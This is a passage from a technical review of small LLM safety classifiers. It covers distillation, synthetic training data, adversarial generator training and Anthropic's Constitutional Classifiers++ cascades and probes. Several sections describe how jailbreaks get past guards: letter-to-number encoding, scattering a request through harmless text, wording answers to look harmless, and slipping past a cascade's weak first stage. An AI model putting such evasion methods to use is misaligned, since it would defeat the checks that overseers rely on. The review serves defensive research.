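A student can also outscore its labeller by averaging out random errors. Suppose the labeller gets 10% of labels wrong at random. Of the harmful texts of a given kind, 90% will be labelled "harmful", and a student that learns this proportion will still flag every such text. Systematic errors don't average out, so if the labeller passes all harmful requests of a certain kind, the student will learn to pass them too.

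Later work by da Cruz Filho and colleagues supports the idea that independent labels matter. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label a corpus that included WildGuardMix, and did not train on WildGuardMix's own labels. They tested their student models on benchmarks that Llama Guard had not helped to label.

None of their students clearly beat the teacher at detecting harm. DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.618 on the adversarial prompts and the teacher had 0.588, with overlapping confidence intervals. On plain prompts, DistilBERT scored 0.500 and the teacher 0.556. The team describes the teacher as a ceiling because every student inherits its blind spots. Most of their students were smaller than HarmAug's and the tests were different, so the labels may not be the only reason the outcomes differed.

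*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by seven of HarmAug's nine authors, is more cautious and states that distilled guards generally do worse than larger ones. It tests the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and calculates the score of an ideal combination, which uses the 8B guard only for items that the 1B guard gets wrong and the 8B guard gets right.

| System | F1 | Items sent to the 8B guard |
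|---|---|---|
| 1B guard alone | 0.670 | 0% |
| 8B guard alone | 0.705 | 100% |
| Ideal combination | 0.810 | 5.09% |

The ideal combination scores much higher than the 8B guard, so the smaller guard must get many items right that the larger one gets wrong. This helps explain how a small student could outscore its teacher on some benchmarks. The ideal combination isn't available in practice, because no one knows in advance which guard is right. The team trained a small network to choose which items to send to the 8B guard, but its average F1 at this task was only about 0.50.

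### Classifier size and the choice of base model

Lee and colleagues trained nine students on the same data, with three runs each. In the table, "backbone" excludes the embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. It can hold most of a small model's parameters but accounts for very little of the computation.

| Student | Total parameters | Backbone | F1 | AUPRC |
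|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-xsmall | 71M | 22M | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| DeBERTa-small | 142M | 44M | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| DeBERTa-base | 184M | 86M | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435M | 304M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 86M | 0.660 | 0.760 |
| BERT-large | 335M | 303M | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 86M | 0.687 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 303M | 0.704 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 494M | 358M | 0.691 | 0.706 |

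In all three families with more than one size, the larger models scored higher on both metrics. DeBERTa's average AUPRC rose by 0.077 from the smallest model to the largest, and the standard deviation across runs was under 0.007 at every size. The size trend is clearer here than in most of the guard families above.

DeBERTa's gain is also much larger than ShieldGemma's. On the two benchmarks that both teams used, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, DeBERTa's average AUPRC rose from 0.719 to 0.817 with a sixfold increase in model size. ShieldGemma gained only 0.016 from a much larger increase. Size may matter most below about half a billion parameters and much less above two billion, at least for undisguised text. *GuardReasoner* falls in between, with an average F1 on prompts of 77.7% at 1 billion parameters and 81.1% at 8 billion. These projects used different models and data, so the comparison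 is only rough.

The choice of base model mattered more than a moderate change in size. At a backbone size of about 303 million parameters, DeBERTa's AUPRC was 0.053 higher than BERT's, while making BERT's backbone 3.5 times larger added only 0.023. DeBERTa-base also outscored BERT-large, although its backbone is less than a third the size. Both architecture and pretraining contributed to the differences between base models. RoBERTa is mostly BERT with better pretraining, and its AUPRC was 0.032 higher than BERT's at the larger size.

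Qwen2-Instruct, the largest student, has the lowest AUPRC. It is a decoder, the type of model used in chatbots. Unlike an encoder, it can't use the words that come after a word when processing it. Lee and colleagues preferred encoders because classification doesn't require generating text.

One weak result from Qwen2 is not enough to show that encoders are better in general. Its F1 of 0.691 is higher than BERT-large's, so its main problem was ranking texts, not classifying them at one threshold. Its AUPRC also varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for DeBERTa-large), which may mean that the training settings didn't suit it. Qwen2 had also been trained as a chatbot, and such training made Anthropic's classifiers less robust.

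Later comparisons of encoders and decoders gave mixed results. Zaratiana and colleagues showed with GLiGuard that a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder can perform nearly as well as much larger decoders. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT had a higher macro-F1 on adversarial prompts than a student built from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (0.618 against 0.568), with confidence intervals that did not overlap. DistilBERT was also about five times faster on an ordinary processor. But it flagged 10.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.8% for the Qwen2.5 student, so its higher score may come from flagging more prompts overall, whether harmful or harmless.

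The smaller encoders in that project raised more false alarms, as the smaller models did in several guard families. MiniLM, with 22 million parameters, flagged 20.7% of harmless prompts, twice as many as DistilBERT, although the two scored similarly on harmful ones. Lee and colleagues did not report false-positive rates for their student models, so it's unclear whether larger DeBERTa models also raise fewer false alarms.

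Developers still have little systematic evidence for choosing between modern encoders and decoders for adversarial safety classification. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically compared them.

### Six generators from 2 to 8 billion parameters

For the generator experiment, Lee and colleagues changed the model that writes the instructions and kept DeBERTa-large as the student. Llama Guard 3 labelled the examples in every case, so a change of labeller can't explain the differences. The last column shows the average AUPRC on the three benchmarks other than ToxicChat.

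| Generator | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC | AUPRC without ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 Instruct | 2B | 0.736 | 0.836 | 0.863 |
| Phi-3.5 Instruct | 3.8B | 0.730 | 0.822 | 0.857 |
| Mistral 0.3 Instruct | 7B | 0.734 | 0.821 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 7B | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 0.735 | 0.819 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 8B | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

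The smallest generator gave the highest AUPRC, and one of the 7-billion-parameter models gave the highest F1. The F1 scores are too close to rank the generators, because they span only 0.009 and the standard deviation across runs reaches 0.016 for some generators.

Gemma's lead in AUPRC is more than three times its standard error, so variation between random seeds probably doesn't explain it, but most of the lead comes from ToxicChat. Without that benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model goes from last place to a tie with Gemma. A developer who chose a generator by its overall average would in effect be choosing the one that did best on ToxicChat.

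The experiment does not isolate the effect of generator size, because the six models also differ in pretraining data and tuning. They come from five families (counting Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 separately). Four are chat models, one is a base model and one has had special fine-tuning. The only two from the same family, the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, are the same size. Their results show how much tuning can matter. On ToxicChat, the chat version led to an AUPRC of 0.714 and the base version to 0.659, a larger difference than Gemma's lead over any of the other chat models.

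Lee and colleagues don't explain why Gemma did best, and its instructions had flaws. Of the 16 they print, six explain why the instruction is harmful or offensive, which no real attacker would do. A student model could learn to rely on these comments instead of the request itself. Another instruction is so mild that Llama Guard 3 gave it a harm score of 0.002. When a separate model does the labelling, a mild instruction like this becomes a correctly labelled harmless example instead of noise.

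GPT-2, a much smaller generator with 124 million parameters, did worse than all six. As a baseline, the team trained it to write prompts that Llama Guard 3 would score as harmful, and added 100,000 of them to the training data. The student's AUPRC was 0.805. The training method also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either, but it suggests that a generator can be too weak.

A baseline with no generator, which swapped, inserted and deleted words in the existing examples or replaced them with synonyms, raised the student's AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.816. That is half of the gain from Gemma's 100,000 instructions, although F1 fell from 0.727 to 0.713. The differences between the six generators are therefore small compared with the benefit of adding variety to the data. For a developer with a similar task, a 2-billion-parameter generator seems good enough, and there is no sign here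 that an 8-billion-parameter one would work better.

### More synthetic data, smaller gains

Lee and colleagues also trained the student on different amounts of synthetic data, from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. The average AUPRC was highest with 100,000, but each increase helped less than the one before. They show the intermediate results only as a curve, without exact values, but the AUPRC was 0.796 with no synthetic data and 0.836 with all of it.

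The benefit also varied by benchmark. The synthetic data raised AUPRC by 0.092 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.072 on ToxicChat, where the classifier receives only prompts, but made almost no difference on HarmBench and WildGuardMix, which include answers. The average F1 rose by 0.008, which could be due to chance.

The team suggests that the gains shrank because the synthetic data became redundant. The generator writes every instruction without seeing the ones it has already written, so it repeats itself more and more. If it had $K$ equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ideas after $n$ instructions would be

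$$K\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right) \approx K\left(1 - e^{-n/K}\right)$$

With $K = 50{,}000$, for example, the first 20,000 instructions would contain about 16,500 different ideas, while the last 20,000 of 100,000 would add only about 3,300 new ones. Real generators produce some topics more often than others, so repetition would set in sooner.

The synthetic data added variety. When Lee and colleagues grouped the instructions by meaning, WildGuardMix formed 65 clusters, and adding the synthetic instructions raised this to 332. The added variety probably explains much of the benefit. But they did not count the clusters at each data size, so the result can't show whether new topics became rarer as the gains shrank. The clustering method also identifies dense groups of similar texts, so some clusters may have appeared only because there were more texts.

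Besides redundancy, another possible explanation is the source of the labels. WildGuardMix has about 87,000 training examples, so with 300,000 synthetic ones added, more than three quarters of the labels came from Llama Guard 3 alone. More synthetic examples would mostly teach the student to agree with its teacher, including on the teacher's mistakes. Labelling the same synthetic examples with a better guard would show how much this matters.

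If redundancy is the cause, choosing examples well should help a developer more than generating more of them. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) provides good evidence for this outside safety. Its image classifiers, trained on synthetic pictures chosen to be informative, matched the accuracy of ordinary synthetic training with 7.5 times less data on one benchmark. Its theoretical analysis also predicts that selecting too strictly reduces accuracy. Lee and colleagues propose a simpler method, showing the generator its earlier instructions and asking for something new, but they did not test it.

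The point at which more synthetic data stops helping may also depend on the size of the model being trained. *Optimsyn* (2026), which covers general knowledge and medical questions rather than safety, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving at around 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples on most benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter model was still improving at 40,000 on most of those reported. Lee and colleagues found that synthetic data helped DeBERTa at every size, but they varied the amount for only one size. A developer with a larger classifier therefore can't use their curve to decide when to stop adding data.

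### Jailbreaks and encoded text

Lee and colleagues tested the student and Llama Guard 3 on prompts from four jailbreak methods: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and Adaptive Attacks. They report that both classifiers detected these attacks effectively, but again do not give the values. All four methods were designed to fool chatbots, and the team does not describe running any of them against the classifiers, so this was a test on fixed jailbreaks despite the name "Adaptive Attacks".

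Another experiment tested the student more directly, this time for false alarms. The team trained a small language model to write prompts that would get a chatbot to give harmful answers, using a safety classifier's score as the reward. Such training tends to exploit a classifier's false alarms, because any text the classifier wrongly scores as harmful earns the reward. The team then used Llama Guard 3 to check whether the answers were really harmful.

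| Classifier used for the reward | Parameters | Reward in training | Harm score from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-R4 | 125M | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HateBERT | 110M | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HarmAug student | 435M | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The prompts that got high scores from the two older classifiers, both built to detect hate speech, led to no harmful answers according to Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 almost entirely confirmed the HarmAug student's scores, and using the student instead of Llama Guard 3 to compute the reward cut the training time from over 17 hours to about 9. Since Llama Guard 3 had also labelled the student's training data, the result mainly shows that the two models agree even on text written to get a high score, and doesn't show how the student handles attackers who try to get a low one.

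Both the student and the teacher failed on CipherChat, with an AUPRC below 0.5. CipherChat attacks hide the request by replacing each letter with its numerical code. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models for 200 steps on 25 encoded pairs of harmful instructions and answers, mixing in WildGuardMix examples to preserve what the models had learned earlier.

The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3, the teacher, took about twice as long to train and still performed poorly on the encoded text. This seems to contradict the Pythia experiments, where larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to become robust. But the student and the teacher differ in architecture as well as size, and the team describes only one set of training settings for both, which may have suited the student better.

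The score may also overstate how broadly the repair works. With so few pairs, the student probably saw each one dozens of times, and the team doesn't say how the test examples differed from the training ones. They also don't mention any harmless encoded text in the training data, so the student may have learned to treat any long string of numbers as dangerous, as some guards in *TRACE* may have done with encoded prompts.

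## Does a larger generator write better training data?

In HarmAug, data from the smallest of six generators gave the best AUPRC, but the generators came from five model families, so the result is weak evidence about size. Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect of generator size on a safety classifier. Developers more often compare classifiers of different sizes. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, compares classifiers with 7 billion and 300 million parameters.

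The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of training data. Three experiments from 2025 used Llama 3 models of different sizes as generators. Generators larger than 3 to 8 billion parameters brought little or no benefit when they only rephrased web pages. But a generator with 70 billion parameters usually did better than one with 8 billion at writing labelled examples for small classifiers, which is much closer to what developers of safety classifiers need.

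### Rephrasing web pages

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to rewrite web pages as clear, encyclopaedia-like prose and as questions and answers. They then trained about 200 models with 1 billion parameters each from scratch on 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text mixed with the rewritten text, which made up between 0.5% and 20% of the mixture.

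Models trained on the 8B generator's text consistently predicted held-out text better than those trained on the 3B generator's. The 70B generator's questions and answers were about as useful for training as the 8B generator's, and its prose was consistently less useful. Kang and colleagues suggest that the 70B generator may have followed the instructions differently, written less varied text or introduced quirks of style, but they did not test these explanations separately.

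Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* for BeyondWeb, a method for generating pretraining data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of it web text and half a rephrased version of the same text. They trained the baseline model on the original web text twice. The scores are average accuracy on 14 general benchmarks.

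| Generator | Accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.5% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.3% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8% | 3.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 3.7 points |

Training data from the 3B generator gave about nine tenths of the gain from the 8B generator's data. The difference was only 0.4 points, so another training run might reverse their order. The 1B generator may be better than its size suggests, since Meta made it by compressing the 8B model.

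The choice of model family mattered more than increasing the generator's size from 3B to 8B parameters. Accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 49.9% across four generators of 7 to 14 billion parameters from different families. The best data came from OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores of the four. Four models are too few to show that a generator's ability is irrelevant, but a developer can't pick the best one by benchmark scores. Maini and colleagues work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in showing that the recipe matters more than model size.

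These results may not carry over to safety data. A model that rephrases a web page takes its facts from the page, but a generator that writes training data for a safety classifier often has only a rule to work from. Pretraining text also has no labels that could be wrong, and models seldom have reason to refuse to rephrase a web page.

Maini and colleagues expect generator size to matter more when the generator has to supply the knowledge itself. One of their comparisons suggests that source material can largely make up for a generator's smaller size. Training on an 8-billion-parameter model's summaries of web pages gave an accuracy of 46.7%. Training on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a much larger model wrote from topic prompts, gave 47.1%. A guard developer might likewise gain more by giving a small generator good source material, such as chemistry texts,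 than by switching to a large one.

### Writing labelled examples for a classifier

Han, Liu and Huang (2025), in *Attributes as Textual Genes*, tested a setup closer to guard training. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to write a few thousand labelled examples per task (27,000 for the largest), and trained RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on them. The six classification tasks include sorting news articles by topic and recognising how two drugs interact, but none concerns safety.

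They compared four ways of prompting the generator:

- SimPrompt names a category and asks for an example of it.
- Curated LLM writes examples in the same way, then discards some according to how a classifier learns from them.
- AttrPrompt also specifies attributes such as length and style.
- Genetic Prompt, the team's own method, picks two real or synthetic examples that differ widely in meaning. The generator writes a new one that takes some attributes from each and changes others.

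The table gives F1 averaged over the six tasks, calculated from the published scores.

| Prompting method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPrompt | 56.5 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| Curated LLM | 52.8 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| AttrPrompt | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| Genetic Prompt | 62.6 | 66.0 | 71.0 |

Larger generators do not help on every task, as Han and colleagues stress, but the 70B generator did better on average than the 8B generator with all four methods, and it did better in 19 of the 24 combinations of task and method. On drug interactions, it led by 5 to 14 points.

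The exceptions are also large. On ChemProt, where the classifier identifies how a chemical affects a protein, SimPrompt's score fell from 64.6 with the 3B generator to 53.5 with the 70B, while Genetic Prompt's rose from 72.9 to 77.2. Data volume explains part of SimPrompt's fall. The classifier scored 61.4 when trained on 1,000 of the 70B generator's 3,000 examples, so the extra examples lowered its score. The generators might have ranked differently at another volume.

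The prompting method mattered at least as much as size. Genetic Prompt with the 3B generator had a higher average than SimPrompt with a generator more than 20 times larger.

### Why size might help or hurt

The way examples are labelled may explain why the 70B generator did well here but not in pretraining. In all four methods, the category in the prompt becomes the example's label. If the generator writes an example that doesn't fit the category, the classifier learns from a wrong label. A larger model probably makes this mistake less often. In HarmAug, Llama Guard 3 labelled every example separately, which would have corrected many such mistakes. That may be one reason HarmAug's six generators gave such similar results. If so, a larger generator would help more when the prompt sets the label than when a good labeller checks each example.

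Wrong labels are especially damaging to a guard. If a developer asks a generator for 50,000 harmful requests and 5% turn out harmless, the training set has 2,500 harmless requests marked as harmful, probably on the same sensitive subjects that legitimate users ask about. A guard trained on them would probably catch fewer attacks at the same FPR, as Anthropic's classifiers did when trained without synthetic harmless examples.

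Domain knowledge probably matters more for writing answers than for writing prompts. A small model can ask how to make a nerve agent without knowing any chemistry, but its answer may be too vague or wrong to look much like a real harmful answer. Difficult harmless text also takes domain knowledge to write. Anthropic's classifiers raised many false alarms on specialist chemistry questions, and a generator that can't write at that level can't supply the harmless examples needed to correct this. A larger generator should therefore help most with output classifiers and technical subjects, although nobody has tested this directly.

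A more capable model does not necessarily write more varied text. Chat training can make a model's answers more uniform, and polished training examples may be a drawback when real users write short, careless messages.

Larger chat models may also refuse more often. Of the Qwen2.5 chat models that Howe and colleagues tested, the smallest refused 56% of harmful requests and the largest refused 98%. If generators refused at these rates, the smallest would need between two and three attempts for each usable example, and the largest about 50. Discarding the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because the requests that a model agrees to write are likely to be milder. Anthropic avoided most refusals by using models without harmlessness training. Developers who can't get such a model at 70 billion parameters may be better off with a smaller one that complies.

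### Changing the process instead of the generator

Two safety projects kept the same generator and changed how they used it. DuoGuard, which Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trains the generator and the classifier against each other. The generator is an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the classifier is Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The team started with about 2 million public examples, 81% of them in English, and repeated these steps:

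1. The generator writes eight new versions of an example in a chosen language, keeping its meaning harmful or harmless as before.
2. The classifier judges them, and the ones it gets wrong join the training set.
3. The team retrains the classifier from scratch on the larger set.
4. The generator trains on pairs of its own texts, learning to prefer those that fooled the classifier.

In the theoretical version, the two models compete over a single quantity:

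$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the generated text $\tilde{x}$ with its intended label $y$. The generator (with parameters $\phi$) is trained to raise this loss and the classifier (with parameters $\theta$) to lower it. The second term penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour $p_{\text{ref}}$. Deng and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\beta$ the two models converge to an equilibrium, where neither can improve its own objective by changing alone. The proof treats both models as freely adjustable probability distributions, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for real networks trained on limited data.

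One weakness of the method, which the formula doesn't show, is that a generated text can count as fooling the classifier because its label is wrong. For example, if the generator turns a harmful English request into a harmless French one, the French text is still labeled harmful, so a classifier that correctly passes it is marked wrong. The text is then added to the training set as harmful, and the generator learns to write more like it. The paper describes filtering and self-checking steps that may catch some of these cases.

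The finished classifier had an average F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Scores in French, Spanish and German rose substantially after the first round, and the scores in all the languages had nearly converged by the second. Only 13% of the new text was in English, and the generator had not yet had any adversarial training when it wrote the first round's text. Most of the gain therefore probably came from adding difficult examples in the other three languages, which were underrepresented in the original data.

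Deng and colleagues also write that stronger generators naturally give better results, but they tested only one. Their benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy, so their results are not evidence about jailbreaks either.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a method from JPMorgan Chase, improves the generator's prompt without changing its weights. A second language model compares a real user query with a synthetic one, tries to tell which is which, and explains how. A third component uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch looks more real. The team then trained one 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 classifier on the final batch and another on text from a single pass through the generator, and tested both on real queries labelled by people. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries.

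| Guard | Test queries | Single pass (macro-F1 / accuracy) | Full pipeline (macro-F1 / accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 154 safe, 46 unsafe | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| Prompt injection | 467 safe, 114 unsafe | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

The difference on off-topic questions is larger than it looks. The published scores imply that the single-pass classifier caught only one or two of the 46 off-topic questions, while the full-pipeline classifier caught about half of them but also flagged roughly one in six acceptable questions.

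The classifier may have learned to recognise machine-written text instead of unsafe subjects. Every safe training example was a real query and every unsafe one was synthetic, so this shortcut would separate them perfectly. It would fail on a test made up entirely of real queries, because they would all look safe. The full pipeline removes many of the signs that text is synthetic, so the classifier has to rely more on the subject. A larger generator might not have fixed the problem, since fluent text can be just as easy to recognise as synthetic as clumsy text.

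Lakara and colleagues do not name the generator, and their test sets are small and private. Their finding still fits the results for Genetic Prompt, where a better procedure made up for a much smaller model. It also fits a claim by DynamoAI, a guardrail vendor, in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) that synthetic data written for specific policies trained better guards than real data did.

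### A larger generator or more text?

So far the comparisons have given each generator the same number of examples or tokens, but a small generator writes each one more cheaply. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations per token, so a compute budget $C$ buys

$$T \approx \frac{C}{2N} \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{T_{8\text{B}}}{T_{70\text{B}}} = \frac{70}{8} = 8.75$$

An 8B generator can write 8.75 times as much text as a 70B one with the same compute. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra text makes up for its lower quality. They trained three models on maths solutions written by either Gemma 2 27B or Gemma 2 9B, with the same compute for each generator. All three, including Gemma 2 27B itself, performed better when trained on the 9B model's solutions.

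This strategy suits maths because a developer can discard most wrong solutions by checking the final answer. Safety examples have no such automatic check, so a guard trained on more text from a weaker generator may learn from more wrong labels.

No later work seems to have repeated the compute-matched comparison for safety classifiers. But a rough version is possible for other classifiers, because Han and colleagues also published scores for training on smaller portions of the 70B generator's data. Generating a sixth of the 70B generator's examples took about 46% more compute than generating the 8B generator's full set. The table gives F1 with Genetic Prompt.

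| Task | 8B, full set | 70B, full set | 70B, one sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.4 | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Forum topics | 50.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 77.0 | 77.2 | 68.2 |
| Drug interactions | 55.9 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| Relations between nouns | 62.3 | 72.3 | 44.9 |
| Relations in news text | 68.4 | 72.8 | 62.9 |

The 70B generator scores higher in every row when both generators write the same number of examples. When both get the same compute budget, the 8B generator writes more examples, and it scores clearly higher in five rows and ties on drug interactions. These datasets are very small, so each additional example still helps a lot. The 70B generator's smaller sets probably also meant fewer training steps, which would have lowered its scores further. With a larger budget, the extra examples would help less, and the 70B generator's better examples could put it ahead.

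Extra text becomes less useful partly because the generator repeats ideas. By the formula used for HarmAug, a larger generator with 50,000 equally likely ideas would produce about 16,500 of them in 20,000 examples and 48,500 in 175,000, so 8.75 times as much text would yield only 2.9 times as many ideas. If the smaller generator had only 15,000 ideas, it could never match the 16,500 that the larger one produces in 20,000 examples, however much it wrote.

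Labelling also reduces the small generator's cost advantage. If a labeller with $M$ parameters reads every example, the cost per token is about $2(N+M)$. With an 8-billion-parameter labeller, the ratio falls from 8.75 to

$$\frac{70+8}{8+8} \approx 4.9$$

With a 70-billion-parameter labeller, it falls to about 1.8. If people do the labelling, as they did for ShieldGemma, cheap text hardly helps.

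Generating training data takes little compute for most guards. A set of 100,000 examples with 200 tokens each has 20 million tokens. On hardware that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, a 70B generator would write it in about eight hours and an 8B generator in just under one. The same hardware would need about 160 days with a 70B generator, and 19 with an 8B one, to write the 10 billion synthetic tokens in each of the BeyondWeb experiments. This difference matters a great deal in pretraining, but a guard developer can usually try both generators on a few thousand examples and keep the one whose data trains the better classifier.

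## Constitutional Classifiers++: robustness gained by changing the design

A developer can also leave a classifier's size and training data largely unchanged and instead change what it reads and when it runs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic took this approach in January 2026 with the successor to its 2025 system. The final version used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's own rebuild of the old system, and attackers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt. The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in compute, because attackers found few serious jailbreaks in any version.

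### Reading each answer with its question

Further testing at Anthropic exposed two weaknesses in the old system. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question, which the output classifier did not receive.

These disguises make the guarded model less capable, because it has to keep up the disguise while it answers. The team tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

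To fix this, the team used an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then, as the model writes its answer, judges each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. They reused the input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and let it read the answers too, without training a new model.

Both systems had thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The team paid people to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier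 worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

With so few vulnerabilities found, the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally robust and each query were an independent attempt, the exchange classifier would have 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

Classifier size also changed slightly. The exchange classifier is a Haiku-sized model that sees the question as well as the answer, while the old output classifier was smaller and saw only the answer. Its larger size is why the exchange classifier takes 50% more compute to run. The team did not report results for a Haiku-sized output classifier that could not see the question, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of seeing the question.

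### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

To reduce compute, the team arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small amount of compute is enough for the first stage, which screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive second stage that determines whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not disrupt the user, so the threshold for passing an exchange to the second stage can be very low.

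If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates a share $r$ of exchanges, the mean cost is

$$\bar{c} = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

The second stage was a new classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third of its size and cost. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking $c_2$ as 1,

$$\bar{c} \approx \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

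The cascade therefore uses less than half as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for $0.333/0.433 \approx 77\%$ of the total, the same share the team reports.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, mainly because of the updated second-stage classifier. That classifier by itself used three times less compute, which the team attributes largely to more efficient ways of running it. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat below the 2.3 that the formula gives. Rounding in the published figures could explain the difference.

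According to the formula, reducing the first stage's compute could save more than escalating less often. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total compute, whereas halving the escalated share from 10% to 5% would save only about 12%.

A cascade's weakness is that it blocks an attack only if both stages flag it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if the weak model classifies an attacker's prompt as harmless, the strong model never checks it. The first stage therefore needs a very high TPR, and the team set its threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests.

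The cascade was about as robust as the exchange classifier, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. None of the paid attackers found a jailbreak that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Probes that read the guarded model

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. The guarded model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe's own arithmetic. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

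$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\big)$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues compared three kinds of probe on the largest of their five models, XL, with separate classifiers built on the smaller ones. The simplest averages the activations over the whole prompt. The second scores every token and keeps a running average that favours recent tokens:

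$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. The highest value that the average reaches becomes the score of the prompt. The third kind adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token. For comparison, the separate classifiers range in cost from 0.6% of XL's (for XS) to 25% (for L).

| Detector | Cost as a share of XL | Performance on the test attacks |
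|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.1% | Below XS |
| Running average | 0.1% | Between S and M |
| Added question | 3% | Between S and M |
| One retrained layer of XL | 4.25% | About equal to L |

All of these costs except the 3% are illustrative, because the real ones depend on details that Anthropic keeps secret.

The simple average fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens pull it down. Suppose 20 tokens out of 1,000 score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05. The average over the whole prompt is only 0.07, but the running average passes 0.9 within five harmful tokens. The two probes learn the same weights and differ only in how they combine the scores, yet the simple-average probe does worse than the smallest separate classifier, while the running-average probe beats a classifier more than three times larger than that one.

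Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades that run a low-compute detector before a full XL classifier. The cascades starting with the running-average probe and the retrained layer did best, cutting compute more than tenfold without a significant loss on fixed test attacks. A cascade uses at least as much compute as its first stage, so one that began with L would use at least 25% as much as XL.

### Training a probe to wait for the harmful part

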